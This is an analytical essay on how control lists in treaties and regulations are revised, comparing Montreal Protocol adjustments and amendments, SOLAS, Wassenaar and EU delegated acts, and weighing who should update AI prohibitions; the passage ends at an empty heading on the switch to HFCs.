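# Fast procedures for amending technology control lists, and whether AI prohibitions need one

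## How control lists work and how gaps open in them

A control list is the part of a treaty or regulation that names the items, substances, practices or parties under control. Governments use such lists to regulate ozone-depleting chemicals, ingredients of chemical weapons, machine tools, advanced computer chips and, since the European Union's AI Act of 2024, certain uses of artificial intelligence. Many lists also set thresholds above which a control applies, such as a chip's performance or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Lists can become outdated as technology changes, so many control regimes have a procedure for revising them without a new treaty or statute. These procedures differ widely in speed and in who can use them. There is disagreement about whether AI prohibitions need a fast procedure and whether a standing technical body should run it, and much of the available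 evidence comes from older regimes.

### Why regulators write lists

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, uses a very simple control list. It defines a "controlled substance" as a substance in one of five annexes, alone or in a mixture. Manufacturers and customs officers can apply this definition by looking up the compound, without having to assess the atmospheric chemistry. The definition covers refrigerant in a storage tank but not refrigerant inside a finished refrigerator, a distinction that is also easy to check.

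Legal scholars treat this as a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) illustrates the trade-off with three possible rules for retiring airline pilots. The first grounds every pilot at sixty, the second grounds any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, and the third uses long tables combining factors such as age, flying experience, blood pressure and eyesight. Diver compared them on three qualities: transparency (the words have an agreed meaning), accessibility (people can apply them without much effort) and congruence (the results fit the purpose). The age limit is by far the most transparent, but it grounds healthy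 sixty-year-olds and may leave some dangerous younger pilots in the air. The "unreasonable risk" version fits the purpose on its face, but people will disagree about it in case after case. The tables might sort pilots well, but they are tedious to use.

Regulators accept a poor fit between a rule and its purpose because transparent rules are easy to administer. More people comply because they can tell what the rule requires, and inspectors can settle disputes quickly. Diver expected to find precise rules especially where an offence is easy to conceal, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Smuggling controlled chips also seems easy to conceal.

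The drawback is that the drafter has to guess in advance which facts will matter. A drafter who guesses wrong can change the rule later, but Diver writes that amendment "is costly and gives rise to social losses in the interim". The procedures for revising control lists are meant to shorten that interim.

Precision also changes behaviour, because a firm that knows exactly where the limit lies can design around it. An essay on financial regulation at Econlib calls precision "a bug rather than a feature" because, in its author's view, bankers always manage to follow the letter of the rules while defeating their spirit. This is an opinion about one industry, and vaguer law has its own weakness. In *Rules and Standards when Compliance Costs are Private*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser modelled a regulator that sets a standard only after watching what firms do. In their model, a firm that is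 large relative to its market chooses its conduct to influence that standard. A rule fixed in advance is less open to this influence, but a firm can still design a product to fall below its limit.

### Five kinds of gap

A gap is conduct that defeats the purpose of a control while staying outside its wording. Five kinds come up repeatedly:

- A substitute that is not on the list. When the Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), manufacturers turned in part to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and which the parties did not list until 2016.
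- A product designed to come in under a threshold. After the United States limited the export of high-performance chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions for Chinese customers that fell below one of the limits.
- An unlisted company standing in for a listed one. A subsidiary whose name does not appear on the US Entity List, the list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, orders what its listed parent cannot.
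- A new route of access to the same thing. A customer who cannot import a controlled chip rents computing time on one in a foreign data centre.
- A harmful practice that nobody had listed. The AI Act's original list of prohibited practices left out "nudification" systems, which generate naked images of real people without their consent.

HFCs do not fit the definition perfectly, since the protocol was mainly meant to protect the ozone layer and HFCs do not harm it. They belong here because their spread was a side effect of the list, and the parties eventually extended the list to cover them.

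Each kind of gap needs a different repair. Fixing a threshold means changing its number. Covering a stand-in company means either adding its name to the list or changing what counts as a listed party, and changing what counts is a much bigger step. Where customers rent chips abroad, the entry describing the chip may already be adequate; the problem is what "export" covers, so adding more chips to the list would not help. An unlisted practice needs a new prohibition with its own definition and exceptions, which legislatures tend to want to write themselves.

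A fast procedure for changing a control list may be available for some gaps but not others. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties can tighten the limits on substances already in the annexes through an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. To add a substance, they have to use the slower amendment procedure in Article 2(10).

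### Procedures for change, from slowest to fastest

| Procedure | Who decides | Whom the change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | States agree a text, then each state decides whether to accept it | Normally only the states that accept it |
| Ordinary legislation | A parliament | Everyone under that country's law |
| Consensus revision | All participating states, any one of which can block | In a voluntary regime, nobody until governments change their own law |
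| Tacit acceptance, or a binding majority vote | A treaty body or meeting of the parties | With tacit acceptance, every party that does not object in time; with a binding vote, every party |
| Delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Everyone under EU law |
| Agency rule with immediate effect | One agency, using powers from the legislature | Everyone under the agency's jurisdiction |

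A state ratifies a treaty when it formally accepts the treaty as binding, usually some time after its representative has signed. *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, traces the practice to a time of slow communications, when a government wanted to check that its envoy had not exceeded instructions. States now use the interval to pass any domestic laws the treaty requires. Until a signatory ratifies, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Amendments also bind only the states that accept them. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), which governs how states make and change treaties, a party that does not join an amending agreement stays under the old text unless the treaty provides otherwise, an exception on which all the faster treaty procedures rely.

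Shipping law shows how slow the default procedure can be. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO, none of the six received enough acceptances to take effect. Early conventions usually required acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and as membership grew, an amendment came to need more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. Amendments to IMO's own constitution have fared only somewhat better. One from November 1991 took effect in December 2008, seventeen years later, and one from November 1993 took effect in November 2002, after nine years. IMO's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* (2021) have the status "not yet in force". These delays arose under a mild form of the procedure, in which acceptance by two thirds of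 the members eventually binds the rest. The 1991 amendment concerned the formal standing of a committee, so its delay shows how long the procedure can take when governments have little reason to hurry.

Ordinary legislation comes next because a statute binds everyone in the country without a further round of acceptances. This ranking reflects how long legislation usually takes, although a determined parliament can pass a statute in days. Diver argues that legislation is usually slow partly because agreement is harder to reach when more people must agree and when their values are further apart.

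The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses), works by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participant objects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* counts 42 participating states and describes a plenary that normally meets once a year, usually in December. That schedule allows fairly quick changes in principle, but *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the list. A growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on those items themselves. Consensus can be faster than tacit acceptance when every state agrees, but it ranks lower because a single state can delay a change indefinitely.

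Tacit acceptance treats a government's silence as consent to an amendment. Under the 1974 version of SOLAS, an amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted two years after governments receive it, unless more than a third of them object or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The Maritime Safety Committee can shorten this period to as little as one year. IMO says amendments usually enter into force in 18 to 24 months, and that amendments which had stalled under the old procedure began to take effect on schedule. IMO is describing its own reform, which calls for some caution, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same organisation dealt with the same subject under both procedures.

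The Montreal Protocol's adjustments go further, since they bind every party, even those that object. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting that includes a majority of the developing-country parties and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary (the office that keeps the official text) circulates it.

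EU legislation may authorise the Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In a legal note on the EU's list of dual-use goods, Jocelyn Pitet describes delegated acts as the regular way to update it. Unlike a delegated act, an agency rule with immediate effect has no waiting period. In the United States, this is usually an interim final rule, which binds before the agency has considered public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export control rules, is the most important user of such rules for AI chips.

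The ranking reflects how many people must say yes, and how easily one of them can say no. It predicts elapsed time only roughly.

### Five dates and what they measure

Comparing cases requires the same dates for each. First known use is the earliest date for which there is evidence that someone used the gap. Formal proposal is the date someone with the right to propose a change submitted it to the deciding body. Adoption is the date that body settled the text, and legal effect is the date the text begins to bind those it addresses. National implementation is the date a government's own law makes the change enforceable against companies and individuals. Time to closure runs from first known use to the date a rule closing the gap becomes binding.

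With an interim final rule, adoption, legal effect and national implementation can all fall on the same day. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, adoption doesn't bind companies, so each country closes the gap separately, and sometimes it stays open in an important country for years. For example, the participating states agreed on controls for surveillance software in December 2013, but BIS did not propose a US version until May 2015. According to NTI, the US government conceded in March 2016 that the text needed renegotiating.

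The measured length of an amendment procedure can change severalfold depending on the starting date. The European Commission issued its 2025 update to the EU dual-use list on 8 September, and Parliament had until 8 November to object, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual Use List* gives 15 November as the date the update took effect, so the procedure took 68 days from issue. But part of the update carried over list changes from the Wassenaar plenary, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) dates to 4–5 December 2024. The procedure took more than eleven months if the count starts at the plenary.

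The update also contained items that Russia had blocked, so they have no Wassenaar adoption date. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its explanation of the act that member states had informed it on 23 May 2025 of further commitments they had all accepted. Counting from that date, the update took just under six months, which excludes the time the items had been blocked in Vienna.

How long a Montreal adjustment takes also depends on where the count starts, though the difference is smaller. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) lists 5 August 1996, eight months later, as the date most of it would become binding. But the protocol requires proposals to reach the parties at least six months before the meeting, so the full process from proposal to legal effect took at least about fourteen months.

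First known use is the fairest starting point for judging harm, because losses begin when people start using a gap. It is also the hardest date to establish, because known use trails actual use by an unknown amount. A regime that monitors its industry closely will record an earlier first use than one that barely monitors it, so the more attentive regime can wrongly appear slower. Any average over completed changes also omits amendments that never entered into force, such as the SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973.

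Finally, the date a rule takes legal effect does not show whether the conduct has stopped. A binding rule may allow the conduct to continue for years. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required developed countries to end production of the main CFCs in 1996, apart from essential uses, but let them produce shrinking amounts for the basic domestic needs of developing countries until the start of 2010. Other rules prohibit the conduct outright, but people continue it anyway. Fourteen United Nations arms embargoes were in force during 2025, and SIPRI found clear evidence of weapons reaching embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen that year. Only production figures, trade data or inspections can establish whether the conduct stopped, and the five dates do not include that information.

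## Four views on who should revise a prohibition

People who agree that control lists go out of date still disagree about who should update them. Some want a standing technical body to do it. Others want to leave the power with legislatures and with states that consent to each change. Some lawyers would rather write prohibitions so broadly that the list matters less, and some governments prefer to act immediately and let their allies follow. Most of the legal literature concerns treaties on the environment, terrorism and human rights, and its main topic is whether a treaty change can bind a state that never accepted it. The case for a technical body relies heavily on that debate, although giving power to a meeting of governments is a smaller step than giving it to experts.

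### Delegating the power to a standing body

If any state can refuse a change to the law that binds it, only changes that benefit every affected state will pass. Guzman (2012) bases his argument in *Against Consent* on this point. A unanimity requirement blocks changes that would do harm overall, but it also blocks changes that would help most states a great deal and hurt one slightly. Supporters can offer the objector concessions, but an objector who expects an offer has a reason to hold out for a better one, and the bargaining often weakens the final text.

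Guzman gives the example of an upstream state that pollutes a river when no rule of international law forbids it. The downstream state can offer money or make threats, but the upstream state has the bargaining advantage of a legal right to pollute. A gap in a control list gives a similar advantage to a state whose companies profit from the gap. If that state has a veto over the list, it can keep the advantage indefinitely. Guzman wants states to give more weight to the non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals already produce, which is a milder remedy than a body with binding powers.

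*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) describes how a small body with binding powers saved a lot of time. When terrorists attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, only four states had ratified a UN convention against the financing of terrorism, too few for it to enter into force. Less than three weeks later, the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1373, which took over the convention's core provisions and bound all 191 UN members. The Council started in better conditions than most list revisions do, because negotiators had already written the text and few governments were inclined to object.

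Delegation may also help because knowledge changes. When an environmental problem is new, states often disagree about how serious it is and see little reason to accept strict limits, yet a treaty with few members will not work. Jutta Brunnée's *COPing with Consent* (2002), which Helfer quotes repeatedly, describes how states usually get around this by first agreeing to modest commitments that many will accept, then tightening them as the science improves. Brunnée considered ordinary treaty-making "too sluggish" to keep up with environmental decline. On this argument, a fast procedure also makes a first treaty easier to agree, because states don't have to get the limits right the first time.

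A conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the treaty's member states, usually does the tightening. Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements*, noted that many environmental treaties since 1970 had created such a conference, along with a secretariat and subsidiary bodies. These arrangements differ from traditional international organisations, but they have powers to develop their treaties' content and monitor compliance. Ulfstein (2012), in *The Public Character of Treaty Law*, wrote that treaty bodies may exercise public powers, including law-making and enforcement.

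These precedents apply only partly to a technical body. In *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, Fitzmaurice (2023) finds that the powers of conferences vary and are generally growing, but a conference remains a political body that usually meets every year or two. Experts sit on its subsidiary bodies, sometimes as individuals rather than national delegates. The treaty on migratory species shows how experts and a conference can work together. Its text defined an endangered species only as one in danger of extinction in all or much of its range. The conference later specified "a very high risk of extinction in the wild" and told the parties to look to assessments by the treaty's Scientific Council or by IUCN, the international conservation union. The parties then added two species to the list of endangered ones. Governments kept the vote while experts assessed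 the risk, whereas a technical body that could amend a prohibition itself would remove that vote.

### Keeping changes with legislatures and consenting states

The best argument for consent concerns political equality and has little to do with speed. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, starts from the fact that states disagree about what the law should be, and argues that requiring the consent of democratic states gives their peoples an equal voice. Her argument holds only if a state respects basic political equality at home and its consent is free, fair and informed. It seems to apply well to AI prohibitions, many of which involve value judgments that expertise in machine learning can't settle, such as how much privacy to give up for better policing.

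Defenders of consent argue that it also helps with enforcement. International law has no police force and relies heavily on states being willing to obey. Helfer notes that ratification lets domestic institutions review an obligation before it binds, and that a government which ratifies stakes its reputation on complying. A state that dislikes a rule imposed on it can try to renegotiate the rule or leave the treaty, but he thinks it is more likely to stay in and ignore the rule. Delegation may therefore bring more states under a prohibition while making them less likely to comply with it.

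The compliance figures Helfer cites for human rights bodies give some support to this worry. According to a 1995 report, states carried out the UN Human Rights Committee's decisions, or said they intended to, in about 30 per cent of cases. A 2003 report on the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights recorded full compliance in 8 per cent of disputes and partial compliance in 47 per cent. By contrast, parties to the European Convention on Human Rights regularly carry out the judgments of its court. Many of these decisions applied existing obligations to individual complaints, and the UN committee's were not legally binding, so the figures are only indirect evidence about list revisions. They do suggest that the institution and its setting matter as much as whether a state accepted the particular decision.

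Helfer uses game theory to explain when states will obey a rule they did not accept. In an assurance game, each state wants to cooperate as long as it expects the others to do so. He places counterterrorism in this group, where a binding rule helps because each state can then expect the rest to comply. In a prisoners' dilemma, each state gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, so making the rule binding does not remove the incentive to break it. Helfer considers global environmental protection closer to this second case, where cooperation depends more on outside pressure and on benefits reserved for states that comply. A ban on exporting a profitable technology looks more like the prisoners' dilemma, since a state that keeps selling gains customers from the states that stop. A ban on a practice that most governments already dislike may be easier to sustain.

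Supporters of delegation argue that it does not bind states against their will, because each state agreed to the procedure when it joined. The articles of the International Monetary Fund, for example, allow three fifths of the members, if they hold 85 per cent of the votes, to make certain amendments that bind everyone. The German jurist Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer quotes, called such advance consent "a pure legal fiction" because a state cannot foresee what later majorities will adopt. His objection seems strongest where the power is open-ended, because a state that lets a body invent new prohibitions can foresee much less than one that only lets it lower a number on an existing list.

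Guzman also doubts that consent reliably predicts compliance. Developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property because they could not join the organisation without it, and compliance has been a major issue ever since. A rule can also do good even if many states break it. War crimes occur in almost every significant conflict, but the prohibition is worth having if it makes them less common. These are good reasons not to treat perfect compliance as the goal, but they are weaker evidence that a dissenting state will obey a new restriction on a technology it wants.

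Treaty practice gives defenders of consent a better reply. Studies that Helfer cites found that treaties which let a majority adopt amendments typically still require ratification, while changes made by tacit acceptance usually pass by consensus. Treaties rarely let a majority impose a change with neither ratification nor a right to object. The Montreal Protocol does so for adjustments, but up to 2005 its parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus. Helfer concluded that nobody had yet tested such procedures on fundamentally divided states. The power to hold a vote may have helped produce the consensus, since an objector who expects to lose has a reason to settle, but the record cannot show whether it did. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, likewise argues that the innovations in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from consent, though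 she asks whether they should.

Coverage becomes uneven when states can decline a change. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, began with a list of 12 substances, and its parties later added more. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, reports that Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11. Someone who favours delegation will see large gaps in coverage. A defender of consent can reply that all three countries remained parties and kept their original obligations. It is hard to know whether they would have joined a treaty that denied them the choice.

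Defenders of consent raise two further concerns, capture and legal certainty. Capture happens when an industry gains undue influence over the body that regulates it. A small technical body may be easier to capture than a legislature because it has fewer members to persuade, and many of the qualified experts work in the industry. But lobbyists can also block bills, and a company that profits from a gap only needs the legislature to do nothing. The concern about capture is therefore weaker when the delegated body may only tighten controls and has to publish its reasons.

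Legal certainty matters most when a violation carries heavy penalties. Companies need to know what the prohibition covers before they act, and who can change it. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty lets its conference take "decisions necessary" for effective implementation. The legal scholar Lukasz Gruszczynski, whose work Fitzmaurice discusses, concluded that this general wording did not empower the conference to make binding rules, in contrast to the Montreal Protocol's express power to adopt adjustments. A delegation that specifies which lists a body may change, and how, would address much of this concern, but the body could then do little about gaps outside its mandate.

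### Writing the prohibition broadly

Another way to deal with unforeseen gaps is to prohibit a purpose or an effect instead of listing the means. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. A new compound made for use as a weapon is therefore prohibited without an amendment.

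Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards helps show when this approach is worthwhile. Rules usually take more effort to write, because the lawmaker has to investigate the subject and settle the details in advance. Standards take more effort to apply, because each person who wants to obey one has to work out what it requires, and a court or regulator has to do so again when it judges their conduct. The lawmaker writes the law once, but people have to apply it every time the question comes up, so which form takes less effort overall depends on how often that happens.

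This can be written as a simple formula. Let $R$ be the cost of writing a rule and $S$ the cost of writing a standard, and let $r$ and $s$ be the costs of applying each of them once. After $n$ uses, the rule has cost $R + nr$ in total and the standard has cost $S + ns$. The rule is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{R - S}{s - r}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $2 million to write and a standard costs $200,000, while each use costs $1,000 under the rule and $10,000 under the standard. The rule saves money after 200 uses. An export control that applies to thousands of shipments a year will reach 200 uses quickly, but a prohibition applied twenty times a year will take ten years, and by then the rule's details may be out of date.

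If a technology changes so quickly that a rule needs replacing every year, the cost of writing each version has to be justified by a single year's use, which favours a broad standard. A cheap and fast amendment procedure favours a rule, because it reduces the cost of each new version. A regulator that can easily update a list has less need for general words, so delegation and broad drafting are partial substitutes.

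Besides cost, Kaplow considers compliance. He expects people to follow standards less closely than rules, since some will guess wrong about what a standard requires and others will not try to find out. He also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple, like Diver's age limit for pilots, or complex, like his tables. A list with many gaps may therefore be too crude, in which case a more detailed list could close some of them without a standard.

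Someone also has to decide what broad wording covers. Fitzmaurice describes a European protocol that required states to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. On a literal reading, a state could have met the target and then let its emissions rise again. The treaty's governing body closed this gap without an amendment, by reaching a "common understanding" that states had to maintain the reduction or go further. That reading, and a similar one of a protocol on nitrogen oxides, later had a serious effect on findings that certain states were not complying.

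Some interpretations change the amendment procedure itself. Under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, an amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the parties, but the text did not make clear which parties to count. In 2011 the conference decided to count only those that had been parties when the amendment was adopted, so that new members would no longer raise the number of acceptances required. Fitzmaurice warns that interpreting a treaty can be almost impossible to distinguish from amending it.

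International courts have given such decisions some legal weight. The International Court of Justice has accepted that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission may help to interpret the whaling treaty if members adopted them by consensus or unanimously. Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025) argues that three recent advisory opinions on climate change, from that court and two others, go further than before in recognising the legal significance of conference decisions. Broad prohibitions therefore still need an institution to keep them up to date, mainly by interpreting them. Supporters of lists will say that this moves the power to revise the law somewhere less visible. The best reply is that general wording at least covers an unforeseen practice from the start, whereas a list does not cover it until somebody adds it.

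### Acting alone and letting allies follow

Governments provide the clearest examples of the remaining view. The United States acted under its own law when it restricted chip exports to China, and the EU and other governments did the same when they controlled items whose listing Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. The legal argument for such action, as Guzman notes, citing the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, is that states may do as they wish unless a rule of international law forbids it. A government that restricts exports from its own territory doesn't need the consent of the customer's government, although a trade agreement may limit what it can do.

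A government acting alone can close its own part of a gap first and persuade others afterwards, whereas a treaty body has to win enough support before it can act. This works best if the government controls something that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. If other suppliers exist, they have a reason to take the lost business, which is the prisoners' dilemma again. Helfer lists pressure from powerful states among the things that can make cooperation work in such cases, so a government with enough influence may be able to get its allies to adopt the same controls.

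The objection is that the allies did not choose the rule they are following. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, discuss the legal scholar Nico Krisch's concern that moving away from formal international law may lead to more hierarchical forms of government. Defenders of consent share that concern. Those who favour a treaty body would add that a national rule reaches only as far as one country's jurisdiction and influence, and that the next government can repeal it. The best reply is that a treaty body can do nothing until states agree to create it, while a government that already has the necessary powers can act now. Unlike most international panels, an agency using powers that its legislature gave it is also answerable to that legislature.

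### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, and evidence will not settle how much a fast decision is worth if fewer people have a say in it. But the views also depend on factual claims that past cases can test:

- Does a shortcut save time? Delegation assumes that formal procedure causes much of the delay. If governments spend years negotiating before they use a fast procedure, or insist on consensus when they could vote, the saving may be small.
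- Do fast rules last? An agency can issue a rule overnight and then have to rewrite it because it contains mistakes, or withdraw it after a change of government. A slower rule may control the conduct for longer.
- Are legislatures too slow? Treaty amendments can take decades, but a parliament that cares about a problem may act within months. The case for keeping prohibitions with legislatures is much stronger if they do this regularly, and not only after a scandal.
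- Does the delay lie in noticing a gap or in deciding what to do about it? If regulators learn of gaps late, better monitoring would help more than a new power to amend. If they know about a gap for years and cannot agree on a response, monitoring will achieve little.
- Does any revision cycle match the pace of AI? A conference that meets once a year may be too slow for a threshold based on chip performance. A prohibition on a harmful purpose may stay accurate for much longer, even when the systems that people use for it change every few months.
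- Would states accept the delegation? The states that could profit most from a gap have the strongest reason to refuse, and a body with extensive powers may end up with few members. Limiting it to small technical changes could attract more of them, but would leave the largest gaps to the slower procedures.

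## The Montreal Protocol: adjustments, amendments and the switch to HFCs

The Montreal Protocol offers an unusually direct test of whether a binding shortcut saves time. At four meetings in the 1990s, the same governments adopted some changes by the fast procedure (adjustment) and others by the slow one (amendment) in the same week. The shortcut has limits, since the parties could not use an adjustment to list the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals.

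### How an adjustment becomes binding

Under the current treaty text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the parties must base an adjustment on the assessments that the treaty's expert panels produce every four years. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme, and the secretariat services the treaty.) After six months' notice of a proposed adjustment, the parties try to reach consensus and vote if they cannot. Once they adopt the adjustment, the depositary (the UN Secretary-General) notifies every party. It binds them six months after that notification, unless the decision sets a different date.

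In the fallback vote, an adjustment needs two thirds of all votes, including a majority among the developing countries and a majority among the other parties. Suppose 100 developing countries and 40 other parties vote. If all the developing countries but only 20 of the others vote in favour, the adjustment fails despite having 120 of 140 votes, because 20 out of 40 is not a majority.

The original *Article 2* of 1987 instead required the two thirds to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of controlled substances. Industrial countries used most of these chemicals at the time, so that rule let them block any change. The London Amendment, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced it with the two majorities and created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. These look like parts of one bargain, in which developing countries accepted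 controls in return for money and a collective veto.

Adjustments can make large changes, as they did for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) reproduces a schedule that gave developed countries until 2010 to end its use. Less than two years later, the parties' 1997 adjustments brought that date forward to 2005 and added a 70 per cent cut from 2003.

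Both schedules allowed exemptions for uses the parties agreed were critical. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *25th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2005), eleven developed countries obtained exemptions totalling 13,256 tonnes for 2005, the year the phase-out was due. These exemptions led to NRDC v. EPA, a US case about whether the parties' later decisions have the force of law.

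Amendments follow a different procedure, set out in Article 9 of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the protocol's parent treaty (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Article 9*). Parties again need six months' notice and must try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, without the double majority needed for an adjustment. On paper, this makes an amendment easier to adopt than an adjustment, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. By default, an amendment takes effect ninety days after two thirds of the parties have ratified it, though the parties have usually set a much lower threshold of twenty ratifications in the amendment itself.

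Adjustments are "binding on all parties", but an adjustment to a substance that was added by amendment affects only the parties that ratified that amendment. For example, the parties first controlled methyl bromide through an amendment in 1992. A country that had not ratified it had no methyl bromide limit for the 1997 adjustments to tighten.

### Two routes from the same meetings

The dates below come mainly from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). Those for 2007 come from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2008). The time since adoption is in brackets.

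| Meeting | Adoption | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 (8 months) | 10 August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 23 September 1993 (10 months) | 14 June 1994 (19 months) |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (8 months) | No amendment |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 4 June 1998 (9 months) | 10 November 1999 (26 months) |
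| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 (8 months) | 25 February 2002 (27 months) |
| Montreal | September 2007 | 14 May 2008 (8 months) | No amendment |

At the four meetings that used both routes, the adjustments took just under nine months on average to take effect, about fifteen months less than the 24 the amendments took. Six of the nine months were the compulsory waiting period. The rest was mostly the time the depositary took to send out the notice, which was two months in 1995–96 and nearly four after Copenhagen.

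An adjustment saves much more time if the aim is to bind most of the world. An amendment may bind only twenty parties when it enters into force, whereas an adjustment binds every party already under the relevant controls on the same day. The European Commission's *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances as Controlled Substances* (2003), which argued for a faster procedure, recorded how long the remaining parties took to ratify amendments. The London Amendment reached 80 parties in February 1994 and 140 in June 2000, ten years after adoption. In February 2003, when the protocol had 184 parties, 144 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, 90 the Montreal Amendment and 46 the Beijing Amendment.

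China and India were among the parties that had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which controlled methyl bromide and set the first limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFC substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer. Both were large and growing markets for refrigeration, so a count of ratifications understates how much their absence mattered. The parties have adopted decisions about ratification at nearly every annual meeting since 1991, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list.

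One reason the fifteen months are less impressive than they sound is that a change can take legal effect long before it alters any country's limit. The 2007 adjustments became binding in May 2008, but the first new limit for developing countries, a freeze on HCFCs, did not apply until 2013. If the parties had waited another fifteen months for ratifications, the freeze could still have started on time for the countries that ratified. Early legal effect does help companies plan, because they know sooner that the change is final.

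The other is that governments spent more time agreeing on amendments than bringing them into force. The European Commission's report identifies the earliest official UNEP document to discuss any of the substances in each amendment as a threat to the ozone layer. This document came 52 months before adoption for London, 38 for Copenhagen and 32 for Beijing. Ratification by the first twenty parties took up a third of the time from that document to entry into force for London and Copenhagen, and a little under half for Beijing. A faster way of bringing changes into force would not have shortened the time before adoption.

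Part of that earlier delay comes from the assessments, which adjustments also need. The panels settled the scope of their 1998 scientific assessment in December 1995. According to the Commission's report, a substance that scientists identified just too late to be included could have gone at least seven years without a formal assessment. The parties can ask for a special study at any time, but according to the report they had not funded one.

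### Failed attempts to extend the shortcut

The parties have known about the problem since the protocol's early years. The 1987 text contained a sentence that seemed to offer a fast route for new substances, under which a decision to add one "shall become effective" once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. But the preceding sentence made the same decisions subject to the ordinary amendment procedure, which requires ratification, so it was unclear what the vote alone would achieve. The London Amendment deleted the sentence about the vote.

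At the same London meeting, the parties recommended reviewing Article 9 to speed up amendments (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/16*). After legal experts looked at the options, the parties to the Vienna Convention concluded in 1993 that there was "no need to expedite the amendment procedure" (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision III/3*).

The European Community tried again in 2004 and resubmitted its plan the following year, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed amendment by the European Community for expedited amendment* (2005). Under its tacit acceptance procedure, a decision to list a new substance would bind every party after two years, except those that had notified the depositary in writing that they could not accept it. The Community presented this right to refuse as a safeguard. The plan would have helped with governments that had no objection but were slow to ratify, though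 it would have done little about those that opposed a listing, since they could opt out in writing. The parties did not adopt it, and new substances still need an amendment.

The industrial solvent n-propyl bromide shows what can happen in the meantime. In April 1997 the protocol's solvents committee advised the parties to consider it urgently, and by 1999 the technical panel was describing rapid growth in its use. The only amendment since Beijing dealt with HFCs, so n-propyl bromide remains outside the protocol almost three decades after the warning. The European Commission argued in its report that such delays let producers build a market and then a lobby to defend it. That is plausible, but the case for listing this solvent was also weaker than most. Estimates of its ozone-depleting potential ranged from 0.0033 to 0.111, compared with about 1 for the main CFCs, so some governments may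 have thought it a low priority.

The London Amendment also included a more modest measure that worked better. It placed HCFCs in a separate annex of "transitional substances", for which countries had to report production and trade but faced no limits yet. When the parties decided to control HCFCs two years later, they already had an annex and a reporting duty. They took no similar early step for HFCs.

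### Why industry switched to HFCs

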